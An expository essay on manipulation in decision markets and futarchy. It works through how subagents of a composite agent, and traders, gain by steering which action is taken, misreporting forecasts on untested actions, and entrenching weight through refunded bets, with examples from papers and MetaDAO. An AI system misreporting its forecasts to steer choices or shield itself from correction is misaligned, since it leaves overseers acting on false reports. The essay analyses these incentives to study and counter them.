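
### Winning by choosing where to be tested

A subagent that influences the agent's action can still profit when the market scores only observations. Suppose the agent sees a success or a failure after each action, and actions x and y both succeed 90% of the time. Subagent A predicts these outcomes well only after x, and subagent B only after y.

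| Action taken | True chance of success | A's forecast | B's forecast | Average change in A's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.37 |
| y | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.37 |

Each time the agent takes x, the logarithm of A's odds against B rises by an average of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5). A and B are equally skilled overall, and if the agent takes x and y equally often, neither gains on average. But if A controls the choice and always has the agent take x, ten typical rounds, with nine successes, put A's odds at 1.8⁹ × 0.2, or about 40 to 1. While the agent keeps taking x, the expected value of B's odds against A stays constant, so B has at most about a 1 in 40 chance of ever returning to even odds. If B had controlled the choice, it could have won in the same way by having the agent take y.

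A's victory makes the agent worse at choosing. Suppose that success is now worth 1.5 after y but still 1 after x, so the true value of y is 1.35 and the true value of x is 0.9. At equal weights, the market's estimate of the chance of success would be 0.7 for both actions, and the agent would correctly prefer y. With A's weight at 40 to 1, the market's estimate for y is only 0.51, so the agent values y at 0.76 and x at 0.89. It takes x and never sees the results that would show its mistake.

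If A trusted its own forecasts, it would choose y and lose. By those forecasts, B is badly overconfident about y, so A would expect its log-odds to rise by 0.51 per round after y and by only 0.37 after x. To choose well, A has to know that its 0.5 after y reflects ignorance, which it could learn from its past record. This steering can also happen without any subagent planning it. In a market with many subagents, some will favour, for unrelated reasons, the actions whose results they happen to predict well. Those subagents will gain weight, and so more power to bring those actions about.

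### Whether this is a fault

As before, the weights correctly record which subagent forecast better. Critch's players would also have little reason to object. Even if B loses, it accepted the bet in advance. B gives success after x a probability of only 0.5, so it expects A to lose weight there and would welcome the test. The players know the policy and each other's beliefs, and each has chosen to keep its own. The machine picks the actions, and its choice already allows for how the results will shift the weights later.

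Subagents inside a composite agent, by contrast, keep influencing its actions after the betting starts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) restates the theorem and leaves this case to future work. B also had no chance to refuse when A chose x, and might have refused if it had seen A's record.

If the subagents shared what they know, the agent could use A's forecasts for x and B's for y, and would assign success its true probability after either action. Critch lists such trade in information as an open problem, and suggests that a player might give up some weight in return for what another player has observed. In the running example, however, A gains weight only while B is wrong about x, so A has no reason to correct B unless B offers something in return. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*,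 makes the related criticism that when the machine knows more than the people it serves, a bargain based on their beliefs leaves them worse off as a group than they could be. Pitis therefore recommends trying to bring their probabilities together.

Critch also leaves open the question of incentive compatibility, or whether the players do best by reporting their beliefs honestly. In the cake example, they don't. Suppose the robot starts with equal weights and believes what it is told, and Bob claims to give red a probability of 50%. If the cake is red, splitting it now scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 28, which beats the 27 for giving Alice everything. If it is green, Bob still gets the whole cake. Bob expects 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29 under his real beliefs, while Alice expects 18, less than she would get from a fixed split. Alice can do the same to Bob, and if both report 50%, the weights never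 change. The table gives Alice's expected utility and then Bob's.

| | Bob reports honestly | Bob reports 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports honestly | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice reports 50% | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each subagent does better by reporting 50% whatever the other does, but if both do so, they lose everything the bet would have gained them. Neither can control the colour of the cake, so removing a subagent's power to steer would not be enough to make it honest. A designer who can read the subagents' beliefs directly does not have this problem.

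### Experiments with two players on a frozen lake

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) describes a simple agent built to follow the theorem. The agent moves on a grid that represents a frozen lake, with a different goal square for each player. Player 1 believes every move works as intended, while player 2 believes each move has a 20% chance of slipping to a neighbouring square. The agent treats its weights as its belief about which player's model is true, and so about which goal will bring a reward.

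In a world without slipping, the agent first headed for player 2's goal. Each successful move multiplied player 1's odds by 1/0.8. After eight such moves, the odds had risen about sixfold, and the agent turned toward player 1's goal. In a slippery world, the agent's first move slipped. Player 1 had given this a probability of zero, so its weight fell to zero at once, and the agent went to player 2's goal.

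Desai and colleagues also measured what the losing player would expect to gain, because a player who expects nothing more from the agent may stop cooperating. From each point on the route, they ran 100 simulations in the world the loser believed in. Player 2's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned away, then fell sharply. Player 1 expected little reward after the first slip. Critch and Russell say that such contracts could help negotiations succeed only if the parties remain willing to honour them after their bets are settled. A losing subagent that still has some influence could break the contract by steering the agent's actions.

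The experiments could not show whether a player can gain by choosing where it is tested. Each player's model treats all moves alike, so no route across the lake would have favoured one player's forecasts.

### Whether better forecasting should earn more say over goals

Critch's rule gives more weight to the better forecaster's goals as well as its forecasts. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) question whether an agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs deserves the respect economists usually give Pareto improvements. Two people can trade an apple for a banana because their tastes differ without either being mistaken, but if they bet on the price of oil because their forecasts differ, at least one of them must be wrong. Gilboa and colleagues therefore count a change as an improvement only if everyone affected prefers it and there is some single belief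 under which they would all still prefer it.

This test still allows people with different beliefs to share risk. In one of their examples, the founder of a company gives it a 90% chance of success but is unwilling to risk her own money, while an investor gives it only 30% but doesn't mind risk. They can agree on a deal that both would also want if they shared the founder's belief. The cake bet fails the test because Alice prefers it to a split only if the probability of red is more than 2/3, and Bob only if it is less than 1/3.

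Other economists call such agreement spurious unanimity. Kurata and Nakamura's *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that it can arise even between people with the same beliefs, if those beliefs are a range of probabilities. In their example, a reform would make one politician gain 30 and another lose 70, or the reverse, depending on events. Both think that either outcome has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Neither will agree that the status quo is at least as good, because each would expect to gain 10 if the outcome that favours them had a probability of 0.8. But together they would lose 40 whatever happens. Pivato's *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence* proposes counting only the shared preferences that remain stable in the long run as people learn more. The cake bet fails this test too, because the loser stops preferring it once the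 colour is known.

These objections apply to the weight the agent gives each subagent's goals, but not to the weight it gives each subagent's forecasts, which is meant to make the agent's predictions accurate whether or not the subagents like the result. A designer could therefore fix the goal weights in advance and let the bets set only the forecasting weights. Alice and Bob would then each get 20 from the cake instead of the 27 each expects from the bet, but a subagent could not advance its own goals just by choosing where it is tested. It could still distort the forecasts the agent acts on.

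## Why forecasters profit from swaying a choice made on their forecasts

A subagent has the most reason to distort its forecasts when the agent uses them to choose an action. Suppose the composite agent now runs a decision market, in which the subagents forecast the chance of success after x and after y, and the agent takes the action with the higher forecast. The agent can score only the forecasts for the action it takes, because it never sees how the other would have turned out.

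Forecasting the outcome of each action separately allows forecasts to be right even when they influence which action is taken. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a Covid-19 forecast. Policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases exceeds 1/2, and distancing always prevents them. No single forecast can then be right, because a high one prevents the cases and a low one lets them happen. But a pair of forecasts can be right if it predicts many cases without distancing and few with it. The forecaster still influences which action the policy makers take, but not what follows from that action. Even so, Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules do not, in general, make correct forecasts the most profitable ones.

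### A lie that scores better than the truth

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first analysed this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). They begin with a single expert who doesn't care which action the agent takes and wants only a high score. The expert believes that action x has a 0.5 chance of success and action y a 0.25 chance. The expert's score is 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred.

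If the expert is honest, the agent takes x, and the expert expects 1 + log 0.5, or about 0.70. If it reports 0.2 for x and 0.25 for y, the agent takes y, and the expert expects

1 + 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 ≈ 0.756.

The false forecast for x costs the expert nothing, because the agent never tests it. The agent's chance of success falls by half.

The logarithmic score is strictly proper, so once the action is fixed, the expert maximizes its expected score by reporting honestly. But the expected score is also higher when the result is easier to predict, and a likely failure is easier to predict than a coin toss. Let h(q) be the score an honest expert expects from an action with success chance q. Strict properness makes h strictly convex, and if the score treats success and failure symmetrically, h(q) equals h(1 − q), so h is lowest at 1/2 and rises toward both ends. An expert rewarded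 this way wants the agent to take the action with the most predictable result, even if that result is failure. The expert would be honest if the agent wanted the same thing. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) shows that a score of this shape suits an agent that picks the action whose forecast is farthest from 1/2.

### Paying one expert to be honest

If the decision rule is deterministic, no score can make honesty about every action strictly best. Suppose two experts agree about x but give y different chances of success, 0.25 and 0.3, and the agent would take x after an honest report from either. If they swapped reports, the agent would still take x, with the same chance of success, so each expert can expect to earn exactly what the other would by being honest. If honesty were strictly best for both, each would have to expect to earn more than the other, which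 is impossible.

Every deterministic rule allows such a pair of experts for at least one of the actions. If forecasts come in whole percentages, there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible reports about two actions. A rule that avoided the problem could assign at most one report to x for each forecast about x, and likewise for y, so it could cover at most 202 of those reports.

The agent can manage with less, since it needs only to take the best action and to have a correct forecast for that one. Chen and Kash call a score quasi-strictly proper if honesty is always among the best reports, and every best report is truthful about any action the agent might take. For an agent that takes the action with the highest forecast, Othman and Sandholm found that no symmetric score meets this standard, and neither did the asymmetric ones already in the literature. They constructed one that does. If the expert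 forecasts p for the action the agent takes, it receives

1 − (1 − p)² after a success, and −p² after a failure.

If the true chance is q, the expected payment is 2pq − p², which equals

q² − (p − q)².

The first term is what an honest expert earns. It rises with the chance of success, so the expert earns most when the agent takes the best action. The second term penalises any error in the forecast. In the example, an honest expert now earns 0.25, while one that gets the agent to take y earns at most 0.0625.

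This is a version of the quadratic score, and Chen and Kash extend it to more than two outcomes. The expert's forecasts imply an expected utility U for the chosen action. If the outcome has utility u, the expert receives 2Uu − U². An honest expert therefore expects to receive U², which rises with U only when U is above zero, so the rule works as long as expected utilities are not negative. The expert then in effect has a stake in how well the agent does. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, develops this approach further.

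### Talking down the better developer

A market scoring rule brings the problem back, because it pays a trader only for improving on the current price. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a project manager who must hire one of two developers and wants the project finished on time. The market puts the chance of success at 60% if the manager hires the first developer and 80% if the manager hires the second. An expert believes the true figures are 70% and 80%.

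If the expert is honest, the manager hires the second developer. The expert earns nothing, because the market was already right about that one. If the manager hires the first developer, the expert earns its improvement on the price. Under the logarithmic score, with natural logarithms, this is worth an average of

0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.022.

So the expert moves x to 70% and pushes y below that, say to 69%. The manager hires the first developer and gives up ten percentage points in the chance of success. The market cancels the bets on the second developer.

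The expert's potential profit from an action depends on how far its belief is from the market price, not on how good the action is. Suppose the market gives a third developer a 5% chance of success and the expert gives only 1%. Correcting that price would be worth 0.025 to the expert, slightly more than correcting the first developer's. If the expert traded last, it would do best to push the prices of both better developers below 1%, so that the manager hires the third, whom the expert thinks is almost certain to fail.

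*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in solar or wind power, whichever is more likely to be profitable. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind 2/5. The expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. If it says so, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because its forecast for wind matches the market's. If it also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 under a quadratic score for knowing that solar was a bad choice.

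### Exaggerating the worse action

Pushing down the price of the better action is risky for any trader who doesn't trade last. If another trader with the same beliefs sees the second developer priced at 69%, it can earn about 0.031 by restoring the price to 80%. The manager then hires the second developer, and the first trader loses the same amount for moving that price the wrong way.

Othman and Sandholm found a safer manipulation, which works even under the score they had designed for a single expert. Suppose a trader believes that x has a 0.8 chance of success and y has a 0.75 chance, while the market price is 0.8 for x and 0.3 for y. The trader leaves the price of x unchanged and raises the price of y to 0.81.

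| | Honest report, agent takes x | y raised to 0.81, agent takes y |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of the trader's forecast | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Expected score of the price it replaced | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Expected profit | 0 | 0.20 |

The trader's own forecast still scores best when the agent takes the better action. But the trader must also pay for the forecast it replaced, and it pays less when that forecast was badly wrong. The trader can affect the second row of the table by changing the action, which it couldn't do if the action were fixed.

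As Chen and Kash point out, the trader risks nothing if others trade after it. If they get the agent to take x, the trader has no bet on x to lose, and if the agent takes y, the trader expects a profit. The next trader with the same beliefs has no reason to correct y's price. Lowering it to 0.75 would make the agent take x, whose price is already correct, so the trader would earn nothing. The market can therefore keep leading the agent to take the worse action.

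Chen and Kash suggest that a trader with slightly different beliefs might free a stuck market. Someone who believes 0.79 for x and 0.74 for y would have a reason to change at least one price. But if this person trades last, correcting both prices would earn only 0.01² = 0.0001, because the agent would take x. Lowering y to 0.74 and x to 0.73 would earn 0.07² = 0.0049, because the agent would still take y, which is the wrong choice.

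Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the incentive. Suppose x is correctly priced, so that an honest trader who prefers x earns nothing. The trader can instead set y's price just above x's. If y was priced higher still, this moves its price toward the truth, which any strictly proper scoring rule rewards. If y was priced too low, the new price overshoots the truth. But when y is almost as good as x, the overshoot is tiny and loses the trader almost nothing, while correcting a large error earns a definite amount. So for any continuous, strictly proper scoring rule, there are prices and beliefs at which a trader profits by exaggerating the value of the worse action.

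Othman and Sandholm therefore looked for scores that made the manipulation less rewarding, although none could eliminate it. Under the quadratic score, a forecaster gains by exaggerating an underpriced y whenever its price is too low by more than y's true disadvantage. In the example, the price was too low by 0.45 and the disadvantage was only 0.05. A designer can do better by penalizing errors more at high probabilities. With a general score, reporting r when the truth is q lowers the expected score by the integral of (s − q)h″(s) from q to r, so h should curve more sharply as the probability rises. If h″(s) is proportional to e^(ks), for example, a forecaster never gains by exaggerating an underpriced action whose true disadvantage is 1/k or more. Setting k to 20 limits the agent's loss from this manipulation to five percentage points.

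This protection leaves traders with very little reason to study actions that look unlikely to succeed. With k at 20, correcting a small error near 0.3 earns about 22,000 times less than correcting an error of the same size near 0.8. The protection also doesn't cover actions that the market overrates. In the energy example, the expert could leave wind at 2/5 and lower solar only to 0.41. The company would still choose solar, and the expert would earn 0.21, almost as much as by calling wind hopeless. No choice of curve stops the last trader from understating the better action's chances, since the agent never scores that lie.

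Another option is to pay each trader the full score of its forecast, without subtracting the old one. The score designed for a single expert then works again for the last trader, but the total payout grows with the number of traders. Chen and Kash suggest making this offer only occasionally, to a trader picked at random. They also observe that a trader has no reason to lie if it trusts the final prices to be right whatever it does. But that is hard to believe near the close of trading. Chen and colleagues extend the impossibility to every decision rule without full support, and propose choosing partly at random and adjusting the payments to match.

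### Subagents with no favourite action

Subagents that bet by Kelly's rule have the same incentive. The price of success after each action is the average of their forecasts, weighted by wealth. Suppose A and B have equal weights. A correctly believes that the chance of success is 0.7 after x and 0.8 after y, while B believes it is 0.5 after x and 0.8 after y. If both report honestly, the prices are 0.6 and 0.8, as in the hiring example. The agent therefore always takes y and succeeds in 80% of rounds. A and B agree about y, so their weights never change.

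Now A claims that y has only a 0.3 chance. The price of y falls to 0.55, so the agent takes x. In the first round, A's log wealth rises by 0.022 on average, the same as the expert's gain in the hiring example, and its log odds against B rise by 0.082. If B never changes its forecasts, A's odds reach about 10 to 1 after 28 typical rounds, during which the agent succeeds only 70% of the time.

A can't set a price by itself, so it needs enough wealth to do this. Even if it gives y a chance of zero, it can bring y's price below x's only if it holds more than 30% of the wealth. If the lie fails and the agent takes y after A has forecast 0.3, the logarithm of A's odds falls by an average of 0.53, which cancels more than six rounds of gains. So A will steer only when it can predict fairly well how the others will bet.

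An expert might also mislead a decision maker because it cares about the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of someone in one division of a company who misreports demand for a product so that research decisions will favour that division. A designer could try to remove this motive by choosing subagents that don't care what the agent does. This would not help with A, which prefers x to y only because it stands to gain from x as a forecaster. Fixing the weight of each subagent's goals in advance would not help either, because A wants more weight for its forecasts.

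A is a better forecaster than B in this example, so it correctly gains weight. But it does so by making the agent take the worse action, and it gains nothing from knowing that y is better. A subagent has the strongest incentive to steer toward actions that its rivals misjudge, so the disagreement that the market learns from also gives subagents a reason to lie.

### Do people and learning programs do this?

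*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) tested the incentive on people recruited online. The researchers excluded nearly half of the candidates for failing a test of the rules. Two urns each held 100 balls, either 32 or 68 of them black, and an automated decision maker had the goal of drawing a black ball. Participants knew exactly what was in the urns and traded in two markets, one for each urn, on a screen that showed the expected payout in each market. In rounds where lying could pay, it paid on average about five times as much as honesty.

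Some people did lie when they traded alone and the decision maker chose the urn with the higher price. In a comparison group where the decision maker drew from both urns, the combined pricing error in the two markets was about 33 points. The error was about 6 points higher for people trading alone in rounds where lying could be profitable. There was no such increase in the other rounds. Across all rounds, the worse urn ended with the higher price 21.8% of the time, compared with 17.4% in the comparison group.

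In a second experiment, each participant traded against one other person. The data are too noisy to establish that manipulation had disappeared, as Teschner and colleagues concluded. The estimated effect on the pricing error was −0.6 points with a standard error of 5, so an effect as large as in the first experiment is quite possible. Teschner and colleagues also note that most traders have a deep habit of pushing prices toward what they believe, and that they felt it themselves while testing the experiment. A subagent selected for its winnings may not have this habit.

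They also mention a real political betting exchange, the American Civics Exchange, which awarded prizes based on prices at a monthly deadline. Traders began to move prices just before the deadline, when nobody had time to respond, and the exchange switched to a random, unannounced closing time. A random closing time would also make it harder for a subagent to be sure of trading last, although the exchange's markets did not choose actions.

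Learning programs are a closer comparison to subagents. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, trained programs to forecast which of two urns was of the desired type, using the colour of a ball drawn from one of them. A principal then picked the urn with the higher forecast. A program working alone usually learned to be honest, although honesty earned it less. Some programs learned to give the other urn a falsely low forecast after a red ball, which was a good sign for the urn it came from. None learned to do so after a blue ball, which made the urn it came from look worse than the other. Only a large lie would then have got that urn chosen, and a lie too small to change the choice lost money. The training method improved a program's strategy in small steps, so it rarely found a lie that was profitable only when large, but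 a subagent that can plan would not have this difficulty.

When three programs reported in turn, the first learned to overstate the chances of both urns and took most of the total score. The others corrected its forecasts, and the principal chose about as well as it did with honest reports. The first program gained because the principal scores a forecast only if it picks that urn, and it tends to pick an urn when later evidence is favourable.

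Suppose, for example, that A's honest forecast is a 0.5 chance of success for both x and y, and B will then learn, separately for each action, whether the true chance is 0.3 or 0.7, both equally likely. If B reports what it learns and the agent takes the better action, the agent takes a 0.3 action only when both chances are 0.3, which happens a quarter of the time. The action it takes therefore succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. By reporting 0.6 for both actions instead of 0.5, A gains an average of 0.02 under the logarithmic score. A gains weight because it knows how the agent chooses, even though it has learned nothing about either action and hasn't changed the agent's choice.

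## Futarchy and bets that are refunded when an action is not taken

The lies described so far gain weight for a subagent through bets on the action that the agent takes. In the futarchy exploit, a subagent that already has a large weight lies to protect it. The subagent forecasts such a bad result for an action that the agent avoids that action, so nobody learns that the forecast was false, and the subagent gets its stake back. It gains no weight but also loses none, so it can make the same bet in every round.

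*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) explains that the market on a rejected policy shuts down because the event it was about can no longer happen. The bets are refunded because there is no result to pay out on, and paying out anyway would require someone to judge what would have happened.

### Turning down ten for five

Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that can take 5 or 10 and whose utility is the number it takes. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate the utility of each action, then picks the action with the higher estimate. It should take the 10, but some logical inductors will make it take the 5 every time. In Garrabrant's construction, one trader starts with most of the wealth and spends it all on conditional contracts, which hold the expected value of taking 5 at its true value of 5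 and the expected value of taking 10 below 5.

In the running example, let x be taking the 5 and y be taking the 10. B forecasts both correctly. A is right about x but stakes everything on y being worth 0. If A has a share w of the wealth, the market's estimate for y is 10(1 − w), which is below 5 whenever w is more than one half.

| A's weight | Market's estimate for y | Agent takes | A's weight afterwards |
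|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4.0 | the 5 | 0.60 |
| 0.51 | 4.9 | the 5 | 0.51 |
| 0.49 | 5.1 | the 10 | 0 |

A single test would ruin A, but A is never tested because it holds 51% of the wealth. Each round, the agent takes x and both subagents forecast x correctly, so the weights don't change and A keeps its 51%. After a thousand rounds, the agent has collected 5,000 instead of 10,000.

A must also avoid losing weight on other questions. If it bet badly on rain, it would soon fall below half and lose everything on y. But weights change only when forecasts differ, so A can keep its share without any skill by copying B's forecast on everything except y. A would keep its weight in the same way even if it sincerely believed the 10 was worthless, and the agent would never find out that A was wrong.

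A needs less wealth when the two actions are close in value. If y were worth 5.5, A would need just over 9%. A also needs less if it can forecast losses as well as low gains. If A forecasts a loss of 1,000 from taking the 10, the market's estimate is 10 − 1,010w, which is below 5 when A holds half of one percent of the wealth. A designer who averages the subagents' forecasts of value should therefore limit how bad a forecast can be.

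The logical inductor's guarantee only limits what efficient traders can earn, so it does not exclude any of this. A trader who knows that the 10 is worth 10 can't profit from correcting the false price, because the agent never takes the 10 and the bet is refunded. A reader asked Garrabrant whether the market could bring in new traders with enough money to keep the probability of every action above some minimum. Another reader replied that this would not cost the rich trader anything. Bets on the 10 are refunded unless the agent takes it, so the agent has to take it now and then, for instance by choosing at random.

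Logic can solve this particular case. The agent's utility is defined as the number it takes, so it is easy to prove that taking 10 yields 10. An agent would take the 10 if its inductor gave every proved statement a price of 1 and kept its other prices consistent with that. This doesn't help an agent that can learn the value of an action only from experience. Something similar might still work in a futarchy if traders could settle bets on untaken actions by argument. Anyone who predicted a disaster would have to supply a short computer program that fits the data so far and forecasts the disaster, and a rival could win the bet with a program that fits equally well and forecasts no disaster. A's money would then be at risk even if the agent never took y. But the market would depend on whoever judges the programs, and a subagent that influenced the judge would have a new way to steer the agent's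 actions.

### Would anyone bet against A?

The usual defence of futarchy is that other traders will correct a false price. According to Helius' *Futarchy and Governance*, Hanson argues that even someone as rich as Bill Gates has only a small part of the market's total capital, so a manipulator can move prices only temporarily. This argument assumes that outside money can enter the market, but the market inside a composite agent is closed, and one subagent may hold most of the wealth.

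Even when A's opponents have more money than A, the refund creates a coordination problem for them. Suppose A stakes 40 on y being worthless, and twelve other subagents have 5 each, which they may bet or keep. The market's estimate for y is 10 times the honest share of the stakes, so the agent takes y only if the honest bets total more than 40, which requires at least nine of the twelve to bet. If eight or fewer bet, the agent takes x and everyone gets a refund. If exactly nine bet, the agent takes y and the nine divide A's 40, gaining about 4.4 each.

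The refund protects A's opponents too. If tying up money in a bet costs nothing, they can't lose by betting on the truth, so all twelve might as well do so. If tying up 5 units costs each of them 0.1, perhaps because they could have used the money elsewhere, they should bet only if they see at least a 2% or 3% chance that enough others will join. That threshold is low, but if everyone expects A to win, nobody bets and A wins. A designer can solve this by requiring every subagent to stake in proportion to its beliefs, as in the Kelly scheme. Then, as long as no forecast can fall below 0, A needs more than half of the wealth to keep the agent from taking the 10.

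The same problem can let a bad proposal through. In a discussion of *Votes as buy orders*, a design that combines voting with futarchy, one participant observed that nobody has a reason to put money against a proposal that is almost certain to fail. But if nobody does, the proposal passes, so such proposals must pass some of the time. One suggested remedy is a fee of 1% of the funds requested, so that people submit only proposals with a reasonable chance of passing.

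When a proposal has one market conditional on its passing and another conditional on its failing, a manipulator can distort the comparison between them in four ways. Whether it has to pay depends on which market it uses.

| Aim | Method | If the proposal passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block it | Push the "pass" price down | Loss | Refund |
| Block it | Push the "fail" price up | Refund | Loss |
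| Force it through | Push the "pass" price up | Loss | Refund |
| Force it through | Push the "fail" price down | Refund | Loss |

Because bets are refunded if a proposal is not adopted, a manipulator who talks up a bad proposal loses money only if it passes. Traders who bet against the manipulator profit only in that case, so they have the most reason to bet when the manipulator seems likely to succeed. A manipulator who talks down a good proposal loses money only if the proposal passes anyway. Traders on the other side then profit only if the manipulator fails, so they have the least reason to bet when it seems likely to succeed. The exploit works by talking down an option, so the fact that markets have resisted attempts to talk one up is weak evidence that they would resist the exploit.

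### The $250,000 attempt on MetaDAO

The best-known attempt to manipulate a working futarchy was of the first kind. It targeted MetaDAO, an organization on the Solana blockchain that launched in November 2023, according to Blockworks' *MetaDAO is making markets into its government*. For every proposal, MetaDAO's software opens two markets in its own token, META. According to Solana Compass' *What is Futarchy?*, traders have five days, after which the software compares the average prices in the "pass" and "fail" markets and carries out the proposal if the "pass" average is higher.

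Ben Hawkins, who worked for the Solana Foundation, proposed that MetaDAO sell him $50,000 worth of META at less than the market price. He then put $250,000 into bidding up the "pass" market, but the proposal failed. According to MetaDAO's pseudonymous founder, Proph3t, in an interview summarized in Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, Hawkins bid about twice the going price, and each time someone sold to him. The sellers reasoned that the proposal would not double the token's value and that they could buy back later at a lower price.

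Hawkins probably lost very little. Because the proposal failed, the rules reversed the trades in the "pass" market, so he got his money back and the sellers got their tokens back, without the profit they had hoped for. If he had won after spending the full sum at double the fair price, he would have lost about $125,000 to get a discount on a $50,000 purchase, so his attempt would have been unprofitable even if it had succeeded. The market was also small, since Proph3t put the volume in each proposal's markets at between $100,000 and $500,000.

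An attacker with more to gain from a proposal could afford the trading losses needed to pass it. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* gives the example of a consultant who asks an organization for $1 million for work it doesn't need. A token will be worth $0.98 if the proposal passes and $1.00 if it fails, and the rules require the "pass" price to be at least 2% higher than the "fail" price. To hold the "pass" price at $1.02, the consultant has to buy every token offered at that price, losing $0.04 on each. If other traders sell 10 million tokens, the consultant loses $400,000 but still gets the $1 million. The attack stops being profitable if they sell 25 million.

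They may not sell that many. Someone who thinks the proposal slightly harmful may still want to keep their tokens, and selling in the "pass" market means giving them up if the proposal passes. Allowing short sales, in which people sell tokens they don't own, lets more opponents trade, but the consultant can deter them by being vague. In another of the essay's examples, a sceptic thinks a secretive deal has a 60% chance of being bad. Selling a million tokens would earn the sceptic $26,000 if the deal is bad but lose $60,000 if it is good. That is an average loss of $8,400, so the sceptic doesn't sell, despite thinking the deal is probably bad.

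A reader replied that the danger is mostly theoretical. If an organization lets someone take 2% of its value, traders will expect more people to try, so the "pass" price should fall by much more than 2%. The reader had reacted this way to a request for an overpaid job at another organization, which might have cost 1% or 2% of that organization's value. If the request had passed, the reader would have cut the price by 5% to 10%. This reaction would make the attack more expensive, but it depends on traders treating approval as a sign of how well the organization is run. That kind of reasoning can also lead a market to reject good proposals.

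Successful blocking is much harder to detect, because it looks like an ordinary rejection. In February 2024, MetaDAO's traders rejected an offer from the investment firm Pantera Capital to buy some of MetaDAO's tokens. They may have been right, but the bets on what would have happened if MetaDAO had accepted were cancelled, and no later price can show whether rejecting the offer was the better choice. MetaDAO's markets have approved one drastic step that insiders might have wanted to prevent, though. SolanaFloor reported that in 2026 token holders used a MetaDAO market to get their money back from Ranger Finance, which had raised $8 million and had allegedly overstated its revenue.

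Traders on Manifold, a website where people bet with play money, played a match of rock, paper, scissors against a user called Tumbles, who had a clear motive to manipulate the market. Tumbles fixed each move in advance. In every round, the traders bet on their chance of winning the whole match given each of the three choices, and the choice with the highest price became their move. Tumbles knew which choice would lose and could also bet until twelve hours before the close. The traders won 4–3. Tumbles did not easily control the market, but the result is only weak evidence that the market resisted manipulation, since evenly matched players would win half of such matches. Participants in the laboratory experiment with urns had a different motive, since their only reason to care which urn was drawn was the money they could make on it.

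### When being chosen is itself news

A conditional price can also mislead when nobody is manipulating it. A sensible bettor considers only the cases where the agent takes the action, which may not be typical. Suppose people bet on what a company's share price will be if its board fires the chief executive. A low price could mean that firing the executive would hurt the company, or just that boards tend to fire executives when a company is already in trouble. The bettors forecast the share price given that they see the board act, but the board needs the price given do(fire), which isolates the effect of the firing. Economists call the difference selection bias. A false forecast survives in the futarchy exploit because nobody tests it, whereas here the forecast may be perfectly accurate and still be a poor guide to whether the board should fire the executive.

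The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in 2025 that this ruins futarchy, and that letting the market make the decision doesn't help. Imagine a coin that is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of heads. A contract that pays $1 for heads is worth 40 cents. Now suppose someone will measure the coin first, then cancel the contract and refund the buyer unless heads is more likely than tails. The contract then counts only if the chance of heads is 60%, so it is worth paying up to 60 cents for it. If a market decides whether to flip the coin, its final price reflects what other people know, so it acts like a less reliable version of the measurement.

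Dynomight then described a case where this changes the ranking of two options. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Whichever coin has the higher price is flipped, and all bets on the other are refunded. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but people should pay more for contracts on coin B if they expect to learn which kind it is before the flip. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and they'll get their money back.

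Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, set up this market with one further rule, that everyone would learn the truth about coin B 24 hours before the close. Traders soon pushed coin B to about 90%. Hanson later modelled the case by assuming that the market flips the wrong coin in some fraction α of cases, whichever kind of coin B turns out to be. A contract on coin B is then worth

0.59(1 − α) / (0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α).

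This gives a price of 90% if traders expect a mistake about 14% of the time. With no mistakes, the price would be 100%.

Ford may have seen the same effect in the mid-2000s, when its employees bet on whether customers would like car features if the company tested them. Features whose bets had low and middling prices did much worse than those prices implied. Employees may have reasoned that Ford would only test a feature with some merit. However, Ford later said that it hadn't shown some of the features to customers, which could explain the result without selection bias.

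### Hanson's reply

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices are biased, but says the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set a price and before someone makes the decision. If nothing new can arrive between the last trade and the decision, the bias disappears. Years earlier, Hanson had recommended ensuring this by allowing people who know what the decision-maker knows to trade, and by having the decision-maker announce the timing of a decision just before making it. Hanson has a financial interest in the question, since MetaDAO hired him as an adviser in February 2025, after its traders bid up the token's price in the market conditional on hiring him. CoinDesk (2025) put his pay at $24,000 in tokens over two years.

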